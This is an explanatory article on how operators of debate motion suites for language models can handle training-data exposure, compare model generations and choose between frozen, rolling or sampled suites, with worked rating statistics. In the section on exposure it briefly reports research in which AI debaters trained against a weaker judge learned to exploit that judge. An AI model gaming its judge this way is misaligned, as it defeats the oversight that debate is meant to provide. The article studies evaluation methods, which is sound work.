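# Versioning and refreshing debate motion suites across model generations

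## Debate motion suites and the problem of comparing successive models

A debate motion suite is a set of contested propositions, called motions, used to compare how well language models debate. For each motion, one debater must argue in support and the other against. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) uses speeches on 76 such topics, including "We should further exploit genetic engineering".

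People who run a debate motion suite usually want to keep using it, because they often want to know whether this year's model debates better than last year's. But the newer model may have trained on the motions and on debates about them. If they replace the motions to avoid this, the old and new scores no longer come from the same test. Few studies follow a debate suite over several versions, so most of the evidence on how tests age comes from other AI benchmarks and from educational testing, and it applies to debate only by analogy.

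### How a debate evaluation runs

Debate between AI systems started as a safety proposal. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested that people could oversee systems more capable than themselves by having two equally capable systems argue over a question while a human or a weaker model decides which is right. Evaluators have since used the format to rank models.

The operator picks a motion, assigns one model to each side and gives both the rules. The models take turns for a set number of rounds. A judge, which can be a person or another model, reads the transcript and picks a winner or gives scores. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, short enough to hold a human judge's attention. Both debaters wrote each turn at the same time and saw only the earlier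 rounds. Carro and colleagues avoided letting one debater answer the other within a round because earlier work had found that this can bias the judge toward whoever speaks second.

In other designs, the number of rounds varies. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turned 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into debates. One model defended the official answer, and the other proposed and defended an alternative. The judge, which was not given the official answer, could name a winner or ask for another round, up to a maximum of five. If there was still no winner, the model defending the official answer won.

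Most motions favour one side at least a little, so the result of a single debate reflects both the strength of the debater and the strength of the case. The usual remedy is a side swap, in which the same two models debate a motion twice, exchanging sides the second time. The side can matter a lot. In Cao and Zhao's debates, the small model Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of the time against the much stronger DeepSeek V3 when defending official answers and 12% when attacking them. Averaging the two gives 17%.

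Swapping the debaters' sides and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments are separate procedures. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a tournament that did both. Every pair of models met, and each model argued both stances. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the experimenters also reversed the order of the arguments and averaged the outcomes. They couldn't reverse the order when the debaters spoke in sequence, so they alternated who opened.

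### What evaluators report

The simplest result is a win rate. Cao and Zhao had eleven models debate each other in every pairing, in both roles, on all 50 questions, for a total of 5,500 debates and 1,000 per model. DeepSeek V3 won 759 of its debates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 718 and Mistral 7B 230. Win rates are easy to read, but they depend on the opponents. DeepSeek V3's 76% would fall if the weakest of its ten opponents were removed from the pool.

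A Bradley–Terry rating takes the opponents into account. The method gives every model i a strength a_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j)))

When two models are equally strong, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A model that is stronger by 1 logit (the unit of strength, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning) has about a 73% chance. A program then estimates all the strengths together, finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. LMArena's open-source package *arena rank* fits this statistical model for a public leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots.

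Leaderboards usually convert logits to a scale like that of chess ratings by multiplying by 400/ln 10, so 1 logit is about 174 points. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament for simulated robots designed by language models, uses the same conversion and notes that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance of winning. A model that wins 60% of its debates against an opponent is about 70 points ahead of it.

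A rating on this scale has no fixed zero. Only the difference a_i − a_j enters the formula, so adding 50 points to every model changes no predicted result, and debate results cannot show which set of numbers is right. Evaluators therefore choose a base by convention. *ArtifactArena* sets the average at 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) starts from 1500. A model rated 1200 on the first list and a model rated 1700 on the second are each 200 points above their list's base, but these ratings don't show whether the two models are equally strong.

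Agreeing on a base would not make two lists comparable either. If both set their average to 1000 but one has stronger contestants, the same model gets a lower rating on that list. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which fits separate ratings for each judge and each group of contestants, warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted". Ratings also shift within a single competition. When Cao and Zhao added one new model, DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0. They considered this change drastic and chose a different rating method, TrueSkill, partly because of it. An 18-point gap between two models is small, giving the higher-rated one roughly a 53% chance of winning, but someone comparing DeepSeek V3's two published ratings would mistake the difference for progress.

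Some evaluators ask for scores as well as verdicts. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts, and five people rated each debate, picking a winner and scoring 11 dimensions of quality from 0 to 100. The model won 51.2% of the time, roughly even with the humans, but it generally scored higher on presentation, such as clarity and formality, and about the same on most matters of substance.

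Scores depend on the judge. Sternlicht and colleagues compared language-model judges with human ones on 631 speeches, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 5. The stronger model judges ranked the speeches in much the same order as the people did but scored them lower. One of them, Qwen-72B, gave machine-written speeches from an old system about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human ratings. An operator who changed judges between two versions of a suite could therefore see average scores drop even though the debaters had not changed.

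When a question has a known answer, evaluators can also report how often the judge gets it right. Carro and colleagues had a strong model argue for true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change just short of statistical significance. Such figures show whether debate helps a judge but do not rank the debaters, which in this study were two copies of the same model. Accuracy also cannot be computed for a contested motion, which has no official answer. A motion suite therefore has to rely mainly on win rates and the ratings that evaluators fit to them.

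### Training cutoff and exposure

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish this date. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from recent biomedical papers, lists the stated cutoffs of eight current models, which range from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Training cutoff dates are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* distinguishes the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable from the date through which its training data runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were January and July 2025. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) independently tested cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looking for points where the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such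 points, in February 2023 and December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B had one in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

The later date is safer for a motion suite. A model may answer questions about a given month's events badly because its training data included few documents from that month, but one of those documents could be a debate transcript. A drop in news knowledge therefore does not rule out exposure, meaning that the training data included a motion, or arguments or debates about it. An early publication date does not prove exposure either, since the developer may never have collected the page.

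Models' exposure to a motion also varies in degree. People argued about genetic engineering long before anyone put it in a suite, so every current model has been trained on some text about it. A published suite adds the exact wording of the motion and, if the operator releases the debates, many arguments written for that wording.

Seeing a debate motion in advance is different from seeing a leaked answer key. In a multiple-choice exam, a model that has seen a question and its answer can repeat the answer without understanding it. A contested motion usually has no correct answer to memorize, and the opponent may say something that appears in no stored text. But a model can learn which arguments people make for each side and which rebuttals meet them. From judged transcripts, it can also learn which arguments won and with what sort of judge. Models could learn from such material because the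 speeches that Sternlicht and colleagues used are public, and Cao and Zhao planned to release all 5,500 of their transcripts.

It is hard to predict how much this helps a debater. Carro and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained debaters against a weaker model as judge, and the debaters learned to exploit that judge. That training deliberately rewarded winning, which is much stronger training than a few stray transcripts among trillions of words. Cao and Zhao, by contrast, found that training a model on their test questions made it far better at answering them but no better at debating them. Neither result closely matches the ordinary case, in which a newer model has read some debates on some of the motions.

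Part of the advantage is legitimate. Knowing the best arguments about nuclear power is part of debating nuclear power well, so a model that has learned more of them has in one sense improved. But a win rate on a fixed list of motions is an unreliable measure of debating in general, because if the gain comes from familiarity with the list, it will not show up on other motions.

Swapping sides cancels the advantage of having the easier side, but not the advantage of having read debates on the motion, because a model that has read them has probably read both sides. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not work well either. *BioStudyBench* cites earlier studies in which models told to respect a past date still drew on later knowledge, so it uses papers from after the models' cutoffs.

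### Keeping the motions or changing them

An operator who keeps the same motions lets exposure to them grow with each generation of models, and this can happen fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a release date of 9 June 2026 and training data up to January. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of 1 September and training data up to June. The releases are less than three months apart, but a suite published in the spring, as Lech Mazur's public debate benchmark was, could not have been in the older model's training data and may be in the newer one's.

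Changing the motions removes that advantage for a while, but it also changes the test. New motions may be more one-sided, more technical, or better suited to one model's style of argument, so win rates can change even when the models have not.

A suite version is a fixed list of motions, with fixed wording, under one version number. An invented example shows how the two problems can occur together. Version 1 of a suite has 120 motions. A year later the operator releases version 2, which keeps 90 of them word for word, drops 30 and adds 30 new ones. An older model has results only on version 1, and its training cutoff falls before that version came out. A newer model has results only on version 2, and its cutoff falls between the two releases, so it may have trained on the 90 kept motions and on published debates about them, but not on the 30 new motions as the suite words them.

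The older and newer models have not debated each other, but a third model, with a cutoff before version 1, has debated the older one on version 1 and the newer one on version 2. This third model can serve as a bridge model, which runs on two or more versions so that models tested on different versions can be compared through it. With sides swapped on every motion, each pairing produces 240 debates.

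Suppose the older model won 120 of its 240 debates against the bridge model (50%) and the newer one won 138 (57.5%). The difference, about 53 points on the rating scale, looks like modest progress. But the newer model won 108 of 180 debates (60%) on the 90 kept motions and only 30 of 60 (50%) on the 30 new ones, the same rate as the older model on version 1.

Exposure would explain this pattern if the newer model argued the kept motions well because it had read debates about them. The pattern could also arise if the 30 new motions happen to suit the bridge model. Or the gap may be due to chance. With only 60 debates on the new motions, chance alone would produce a difference of ten percentage points or more about one time in six, even if all the debates were independent.

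## Measuring whether old motions favour newer models

How much exposure distorts a comparison depends on which participants have it. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this easy to work out in log-odds form, where exposure adds a second difference to the difference in strength:

log-odds that the newer model wins = (a_new − a_old) + (x_new − x_old)

The a terms are the models' strengths, as before. The x terms are what each model gains from exposure to the motion, also in logits, and x is zero for a model with no exposure. Debates on old motions measure only the combined effect of strength and exposure, so running more of them cannot separate the two.

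### The exposure cases

If neither debater has had exposure to the motion, both x terms are zero and the result depends only on strength. A newer model that is stronger by 0.2 logits wins about 55% of its debates. This applies when the operator wrote the motion after both training cutoffs or has kept it private.

If exposure gives both debaters a gain of 0.3 logits, the gains cancel and the newer model still wins 55%. But two models can learn different amounts from the same transcripts, and unequal gains don't fully cancel. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that larger models can memorize more text word for word. The newer model is often the larger one, so it may gain more.

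If only the newer model has exposure, the effect doesn't cancel out. The newer model's log-odds rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and its win rate from 55% to 62%, which looks like 52 rating points of extra progress. This is likely whenever a suite came out between the two models' training cutoffs. If instead the newer model's developer filtered the suite out of the training data and the older model's developer did not, progress would look smaller than it is.

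Exam-style benchmarks show the same contrast. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on reworded versions, which the models were less likely to have memorized. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. A model gained clearly more than its peers from the original wording in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. Uneven exposure had a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a model deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places when scored on the reworded ones.

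The first result is less reassuring for a debate suite than it sounds. All four benchmarks were public by 2021, before any of the 47 models came out, so every model could have been trained on them. When a debate suite is released between two generations of models, only the newer generation could have been trained on it.

A judge's exposure to old motions differs from a debater's because the judge reads both sides. If it has learned from old transcripts that one side of a motion usually wins, it may favour that side, but swapping sides gives each debater that advantage once. The swap doesn't help if the judge has learned to prefer particular arguments and only the newer debater has learned them from the same transcripts. This seems most likely when the judge and the newer debater come from the same developer and share training data.

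### An experiment with a deliberately exposed debater

Cao and Zhao deliberately fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 MMLU-Pro questions used in their debates before having it debate. Its accuracy on those questions as an ordinary exam rose from 50% to 82%.

The fine-tuned model won 46% of the time against the original, where equal models would each win 50%. It won 16% of the time against DeepSeek V3, compared with 17% for the original. Cao and Zhao concluded that the training had improved the model's memory but not its understanding, and that debate resists this kind of contamination.

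The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With 50 questions and two roles, each pairing had about 100 debates. The standard error of a win rate is then about 5 percentage points, so 46 wins in 100 would be unremarkable for two equal models. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 56%, or from 96 rating points below the original to 40 points above it. A 40-point advantage would matter on most leaderboards, and this experiment could not have ruled it out.

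Against DeepSeek V3, the model's total fell by only one win, from 17 to 16. Cao and Zhao stress that it got much worse at attacking official answers, where its win rate halved from 12% to 6%, but that was a drop from six wins to three. Its wins when defending rose from 11 to 13.

More debates would fix the noise, but they would not make the experiment a good guide to contested motions. The questions had official answers, and the defending model was given the answer in its prompt, so it gained little from having memorized it. The attacking model's prompt said the official answer was wrong and asked for another one, so remembering the answer could easily hinder it. On a contested motion, a model can use what it has read to argue either side.

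The fine-tuned model also learned exam answers rather than arguments. Such training may make a small model worse at sustained argument, which could hide a benefit from exposure. A better test would train a model on published transcripts for half of a suite's motions and then have it debate both halves.

Cao and Zhao ran the same four-model tournament under seven judges, including the fine-tuned Llama, with 300 debates per debater under each judge. Under the original Llama, Mistral Large won 167 debates, GPT-4o mini 162, Mixtral 8×7B 144 and Mistral 7B 127. Under the fine-tuned Llama, they won 169, 167, 147 and 117. The ranking was the same, and four of the other five judges also produced it. This is some evidence that swapping roles protects a ranking from a judge that has seen the questions. But none of the four debaters had trained on the questions, so the tournament did not test what happens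 when the judge and a debater have both seen them.

### Searching training data for motions

A more direct check is to search for the motions in training data. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a searchable index of 45.6 terabytes of text, covering two open training datasets (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three web crawls from early 2025. A user can count how often an exact string appears and retrieve the documents that contain it.

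Xu and colleagues check a benchmark by cutting each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, with a new piece starting at every word. They call a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur in the corpus. By this measure, 27.7% of a sample from the MMLU exam and 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty in the DCLM-baseline corpus.

Newer benchmarks start clean and then leak into later web crawls. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no dirty questions in the two older datasets, but 0.9% were dirty in one of the 2025 crawls and 2% in the next. Over the same two crawls, the share for GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%, so a model's exposure depends partly on which crawls its developer used.

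Motions are so short that they need a different procedure. "We should further exploit genetic engineering" has 45 characters, which does not fill one piece. An operator can search for the whole motion, but short strings also turn up by coincidence, and Xu and colleagues traced their false matches to very short questions. A distinctive sentence of 15 or 20 words from a published debate speech is a better search term because it is very unlikely to appear twice by chance. The operator should search for both and read the documents found, since a page that only lists the motions gives a model much less to learn from than a full transcript with a verdict.

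Exact search misses reworded text, and even a changed capital letter hides a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words. On 2,564 benchmark questions, exact matching flagged 338, and the tolerant search added 36, of which 29 turned out to be real. Because the tool still compares texts word by word, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", let alone two speeches that make the same argument in different sentences.

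In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of training data for Olmo 3, an open model, for text close in meaning to benchmark questions. They converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. For two programming benchmarks, they then had a language model decide which of the closest matches posed the same problem as a test question. Every problem in MBPP and 76% of the problems in CodeForces had at least one such duplicate. No single standard filter for cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

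For motions, this method would probably flag too many pages, because it is hard to distinguish a page that discusses genetic engineering from one that prepares a model for a particular debate about it.

The larger obstacle is that most developers of leading models don't publish their training data. A match in a public crawl shows only that a model could have trained on the page. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because developers also use other data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats such contamination as a property of a particular training run. When a benchmark comes out, nobody can certify that future models won't train on it, and whoever publishes a model's score is best placed to disclose whether that model trained on the benchmark.

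Researchers without access to a model's training data can look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions, hid one wrong option from each, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. All three guessed correctly much more often on older public benchmarks than on newly generated questions.

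A motion has no answer options that could be used to test a model's memory, but an operator could show the model the opening of a published speech and check whether it produces the actual next sentence. A model that does has almost certainly trained on the speech, though one that doesn't may still have learned the argument.

### Comparing two models on old and new motions

Search and memory tests can show that exposure is likely, but not how much it changes the results. An operator can estimate this effect by comparing an older and a newer model on old and new motions. The old motions came out between the two models' training cutoffs, so only the newer model could have been trained on them. The new motions came out after both cutoffs.

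| | Old motions | New motions |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | a_new + x | a_new |
| Older model | a_old | a_old |
| Newer minus older | a_new − a_old + x | a_new − a_old |

Subtracting the difference between the two models on new motions from their difference on old motions leaves x, the newer model's gain from exposure. If the two models debate each other, every result already reflects the difference between them, so the operator needs only two win rates, one on old motions and one on new. Having each model debate a third one instead requires four win rates, one for each model on each set of motions, and gives a noisier estimate.

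In the earlier example, the suite's second version has 90 old motions and 30 new ones. Suppose the older model is still available and the operator has the two models debate each motion twice, swapping sides. The newer model wins 122 of the 180 debates on old motions (67.8%) and 36 of the 60 on new ones (60%).

The log-odds are ln(122/58) = 0.74 on the old motions and ln(36/24) = 0.41 on the new ones. The gap is 0.34 logits, or 59 rating points. Taken at face value, exposure accounts for nearly half of the newer model's lead on the old motions. The standard error of the gap follows from the four counts of wins and losses:

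√(1/122 + 1/58 + 1/36 + 1/24) = 0.31

The gap is 1.1 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from −46 to +164 points. These results are compatible with no exposure effect, and with one large enough to explain the newer model's entire lead on the old motions.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 debates on new motions. If the old set stayed at 180 debates and the win rates didn't change, the operator would need about 960 debates on new motions to bring the gap to 1.96 standard errors. With two debates per motion, that means writing 480 motions. Even then, the operator would have only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of this size, because about half of the estimates would fall below the true value.

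Going beyond 960 hardly helps. The 180 old debates alone contribute a standard error of 0.16, so even with unlimited new motions the gap would reach only 2.1 standard errors. Enlarging both sets would reach the same threshold with far fewer debates, about 295 on each set or fewer than 600 in total.

All of this assumes that the debates are independent, which is usually too optimistic. If the newer model happens to be especially good on nuclear power, it will tend to win that motion from both sides, and the second debate adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect:

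design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of debates per motion and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of debates by the design effect gives the number of independent debates that would be equally informative. With two debates per motion and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.2. The 60 debates on new motions are then as informative as 50 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap rises from 0.31 to 0.34.

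The loss becomes severe if the operator reaches 960 debates by repeating the 30 new motions, which takes 32 debates per motion. At the same correlation, the design effect is 7.2, so the 960 debates provide only as much information as about 133 independent ones. Writing more motions helps far more than rerunning the same ones.

One-sided motions have the opposite effect when two models debate a motion twice, swapping sides. Whichever model has the easier side tends to win, so the newer model often wins one debate and loses the other, and the correlation between the two results can be negative. A bootstrap by motion accounts for both effects, so the operator does not need to know which is larger. It draws motions at random with replacement, keeps all the debates on each one together, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives a standard error.

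### Other explanations for a gap

Even a gap well above the noise measures exposure only if the newer model's lead would have been the same on old and new motions without exposure. New motions about recent events, for example, break this condition because the newer model knows more about those events. The resulting advantage on new motions can hide an exposure effect on the old ones.

A difference in balance between the two sets is easier to overlook. Suppose the newer model is 0.74 logits stronger and has had no exposure to either set. On balanced motions it wins 68% of its debates. On motions where one side has an advantage of 2 logits, it wins 94% from the easier side and 22% from the harder one, for an average of 58%. If the new motions all had this advantage and the old ones were balanced, the operator would see a gap slightly larger than the one in the worked example. Trial debates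 between other models can show whether the two sets are about equally balanced.

Studies that estimate contamination from dates have run into similar problems. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's predictions for periods before and after its knowledge boundary. The model succeeded 74.4% of the time for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (interval −5.3 to +8.5). The periods also differed in number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the study draws no conclusion about the effect of contamination.

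Xiao and Cheng first grouped models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. The newer models were more exposed and more capable, so the method could not separate the two effects. With 69 models, the estimated effect on GSM8K was strongly positive or negative depending on how they averaged it. They got a stable, positive estimate only from a benchmark that came out midway through the models' release dates, where the exposed and unexposed groups overlapped in ability. For a debate suite, this is a reason to repeat the comparison with several pairs of older and newer models that are close in strength.

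*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closest to the two-by-two design. It tracks individual benchmark questions across models trained on text up to different years and, after adjusting for each question's difficulty and each year's general progress, finds no extra improvement after a question's release. A search of 55 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text also found little overlap with the questions, most of it from their source pages. The paper presents this as evidence against leakage as the main explanation for its results, but its sample of each year's text was too small to rule leakage out.

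The absence of a gap is also weak evidence because whether one appears may depend on how the questions were written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from dated research papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, models generally did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. In one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. On questions that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on papers published after their cutoffs.

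The models could have read the papers and still produced the second result. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The method ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. How much exposure a test reveals therefore depends on how closely it resembles the training text. Two models can argue a familiar motion in unfamiliar words, so a debate suite may also miss real exposure.

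Matching each new item to an old one reduces the risk that the two sets differ in difficulty. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which some popular models were up to 13% less accurate on a private set of problems written to mirror GSM8K.

Rewording the old items takes less work than writing new ones. For *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics problems, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the problem statements and tested 12 models on both versions. Only o1-mini did noticeably worse on the rewritten problems, by 4.0 percentage points with a margin of 3.6, and the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. An operator who checks every new model needs the same correction, which for 12 models raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 2.9 standard errors.

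Rewording works less well for motions than for exam questions. Arguments that a model has learned for a motion to "further exploit" genetic engineering work just as well for a motion to "expand the use of" it. To match an old motion, a new one has to require different arguments but be about as hard and as balanced.

Exposure to old motions may also help a model on new ones, in which case the two-by-two comparison will underestimate the effect of exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the unseen half, so comparing the two halves would have shown no effect. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, so the same comparison would have shown most of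 the effect.

A model that has read hundreds of transcripts from one debate suite may similarly learn the format and what the judge rewards, which would help it on any motion in that suite. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a separate benchmark from the same field. For debate, that would be a set of motions from another source, with different rules and a different judge. If the newer model leads by a wide margin on both the old and new motions in the suite but by much less on the separate set, familiarity with the suite is one possible reason, although the change of rules or judge could also be responsible.

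## Choosing a frozen, rolling or split suite

An operator can seldom measure the effect of exposure precisely, so the suite's policy on changing motions has to allow for it in advance. The right policy depends on whether the operator wants to rank current models, which calls for new motions, or track a trend over several years, which calls for unchanged ones. A single set of public motions can't serve both purposes for long.

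Operators have five main options. They can freeze the suite, replace part of it on a schedule, sample motions from a growing bank, write a new set for each edition, or run a frozen part beside a rolling one.

### Freezing the suite

The motions in a frozen suite never change after release, so anyone can run a new debater on the same list years later. This works best for controlled comparisons, such as one model under two sets of instructions or one set of debates under two judges. Exposure to the motions matters less in these comparisons because the debaters on both sides of the comparison have had the same amount of it. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a review of 242 studies of AI systems that repair software, similarly recommends static benchmarks for comparing methods under a stable protocol and continually updated ones for judging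 the latest models.

A debating task from 2025 shows how useful a fixed set can be after the event. Touché, an annual series of shared tasks on argumentation, invited teams to build systems that argue against a simulated user. Fröbe, Kiesel and Stein (2025) published the task's 100 claims as *TOUCHÉ 25 RAD Claims*. They selected the claims from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The organisers also fixed the evidence by giving the systems a collection of 300,000 arguments to search, according to Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (2025).

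After the competition, the organisers released the debates and the verdicts on them, an archive of 4,000 responses from eight systems. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) reanalysed this archive in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*. The official annotators had checked each response against four criteria, including relevance and reliance on the arguments the system had retrieved. By the annotators' scores, the organisers' simple baseline averaged 0.62 and beat four of the six language models that Miyaguchi and Johnston had entered. When they averaged the model judges' scores instead, all six of their models beat the baseline.

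Miyaguchi and Johnston could also trace the disagreement to single exchanges without running new debates. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, one system argued for the same side as its opponent. The official annotators failed that response on all four criteria, while six leading language models acting as judges passed it on all four.

The same task can't yet show how debating has changed from year to year. Touché's 2026 edition had no debating task, so its organisers neither kept nor replaced the 2025 claims. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes one of that year's four tasks, and *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists the others, which concern claims about causes, identifying arguments, and advertisements in generated text. Anyone who reuses the 2025 claims should assume that a newer model has seen them in training, because they came from public forum threads and, by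 May 2025, the second version of the dataset *TOUCHÉ 25 RAD Claims* (2025) also included a simulated debate on each one.

The main weakness of every public frozen suite is that newer models may have seen its motions in training. The frozen results can't reveal this exposure, because exposure and progress both appear as newer models winning more.

Frozen motions can also go out of date. If a government adopts the policy that a motion proposes, or a scientific dispute ends, one side may become much easier to argue. Both models then tend to win from that side and lose from the other, so their side-swapped results move towards 50%. An operator can spot this by counting the motions on which the same side wins both debates. If the count rises from year to year, the suite is becoming less able to separate models.

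### Replacing part of the suite on a schedule

A rolling suite avoids some of this by replacing a fixed share of its motions at each update. Suppose an operator replaces 20 of 120 motions each time. If the oldest always go first, two versions three updates apart share 60 motions, and two versions six updates apart share none. If the operator instead picks the 20 at random, about 40 of the original motions survive six updates, since (5/6)⁶ is roughly one-third. Random replacement keeps more motions in common between distant versions, but it also leaves some old and widely read motions in the suite.

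*LiveBench*, a broad test of language models in areas such as mathematics, coding and data analysis, started with a policy of this kind. White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set would turn over in about six months. They mainly replaced the oldest tasks and those that were easiest for current models. They also withheld new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the leaderboard's questions were private at any time.

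After two updates, White and colleagues found that the rank correlation between each version and the next was above 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. Among models that had been on the leaderboard throughout, the mean and median scores had fallen by about 1.2% since the original release.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the versions shared most of their questions. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910 without replacing any, and the second replaced 132 of the resulting 1,000. Each new version therefore took about 90% of its questions from the one before, and two tests with that much overlap will usually rank models alike. The correlations provide little evidence about whether rankings would still agree once all of a suite's questions have been replaced.

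Rank correlation can also be very high when many models have changed rank slightly. In a list of 40 models, 15 separate pairs of neighbours could trade places and the Spearman rank correlation would still be above 0.997. A high correlation therefore doesn't establish that this year's best model is really ahead of the runner-up.

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show that scores had kept their meaning, because every model could lose ten points at an update without changing the order. The 1.2% drop in LiveBench is a small example. The models were the same, so the drop came from the questions, and the policy of replacing the easiest tasks made it likely. A new model tested only on the later version would score slightly lower than it would have on the original, so a reader comparing its published score with an older model's score on the original would underestimate its progress.

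In a debate suite, a change of level can appear as a change in the gaps between models. In the earlier example of two models 0.74 logits apart, replacing balanced motions with one-sided ones leaves their ranks unchanged but cuts the stronger model's apparent lead from about 129 rating points to about 56. A reader could take this as a sign that the weaker model's developer is catching up.

LiveBench is also easier to score and refresh than a debate suite, because its questions have correct answers that a program can check, and many are quick to produce. For one task, the developers take the abstracts of new scientific papers and insert typing errors for the model to correct. A debate motion needs an author and someone to check that both sides have a reasonable case. Jiang and colleagues found that producing new items is a general problem for continually updated software benchmarks, since building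 them by hand is too expensive to repeat often and the quality of automatically generated items is hard to guarantee.

The questions outsiders can run may also be older than a suite's published schedule suggests. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, an undated page in a UK government library of AI evaluations, still describes a complete refresh every six months and a delay before the newest questions are released. SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, an undated summary of the project's code repository, mentions monthly releases but dates the most recent public questions to 25 November 2024. Anyone who runs those questions on a model from late 2026 is using a two-year-old frozen test.

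Every score from a rolling suite should therefore be reported with the date of the version used. Inspect Evals lets users choose a LiveBench release by date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that each release fixes the tasks and the scoring rules, so results within one release are comparable. Comparing results from different releases takes a further step, such as running some of the same models on both. If those models' scores all shift in the same direction at an update, the new motions are the likely cause.

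### Sampling from a growing bank

An operator can keep all the old motions, record when each one first appeared, and add new ones over time. For any comparison, the operator samples motions that first appeared after the training cutoffs of all the models involved. The older motions can still be used to measure exposure by comparing results on old and new motions.

LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, works this way. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, its latest public release as of 10 July 2026 contained 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Many months of those problems are new to a model whose training data ended in mid-2024. But the eight current models that *BioStudyBench* lists all have training cutoffs after April 2025, so none of the problems are new to them. A growing bank becomes a frozen suite if it isn't regularly updated, even though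 the dates on its problems still make it look like a safeguard.

The remedy is to report how many motions are newer than the latest cutoff among the models being compared. If only 25 of a bank's 700 motions are, the effective size of the test is 25.

Lech Mazur's debate benchmark is the closest example from debate itself. Mazur describes it as live rather than frozen. Its June 2026 snapshot had 683 topics, 678 of which were used in its 1,569 rated matchups. Each matchup consists of two debates with the sides swapped, so the ratings are based on 3,138 debates.

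That is an average of only 2.3 matchups per topic, which means few models meet on the same motion. In a hypothetical pool of 20 models, which can form 190 pairs, any two models would face each other about eight times in total if the benchmark picked pairs at random. Even including topics on which they faced different opponents, they would have only about 30 of the 678 topics in common.

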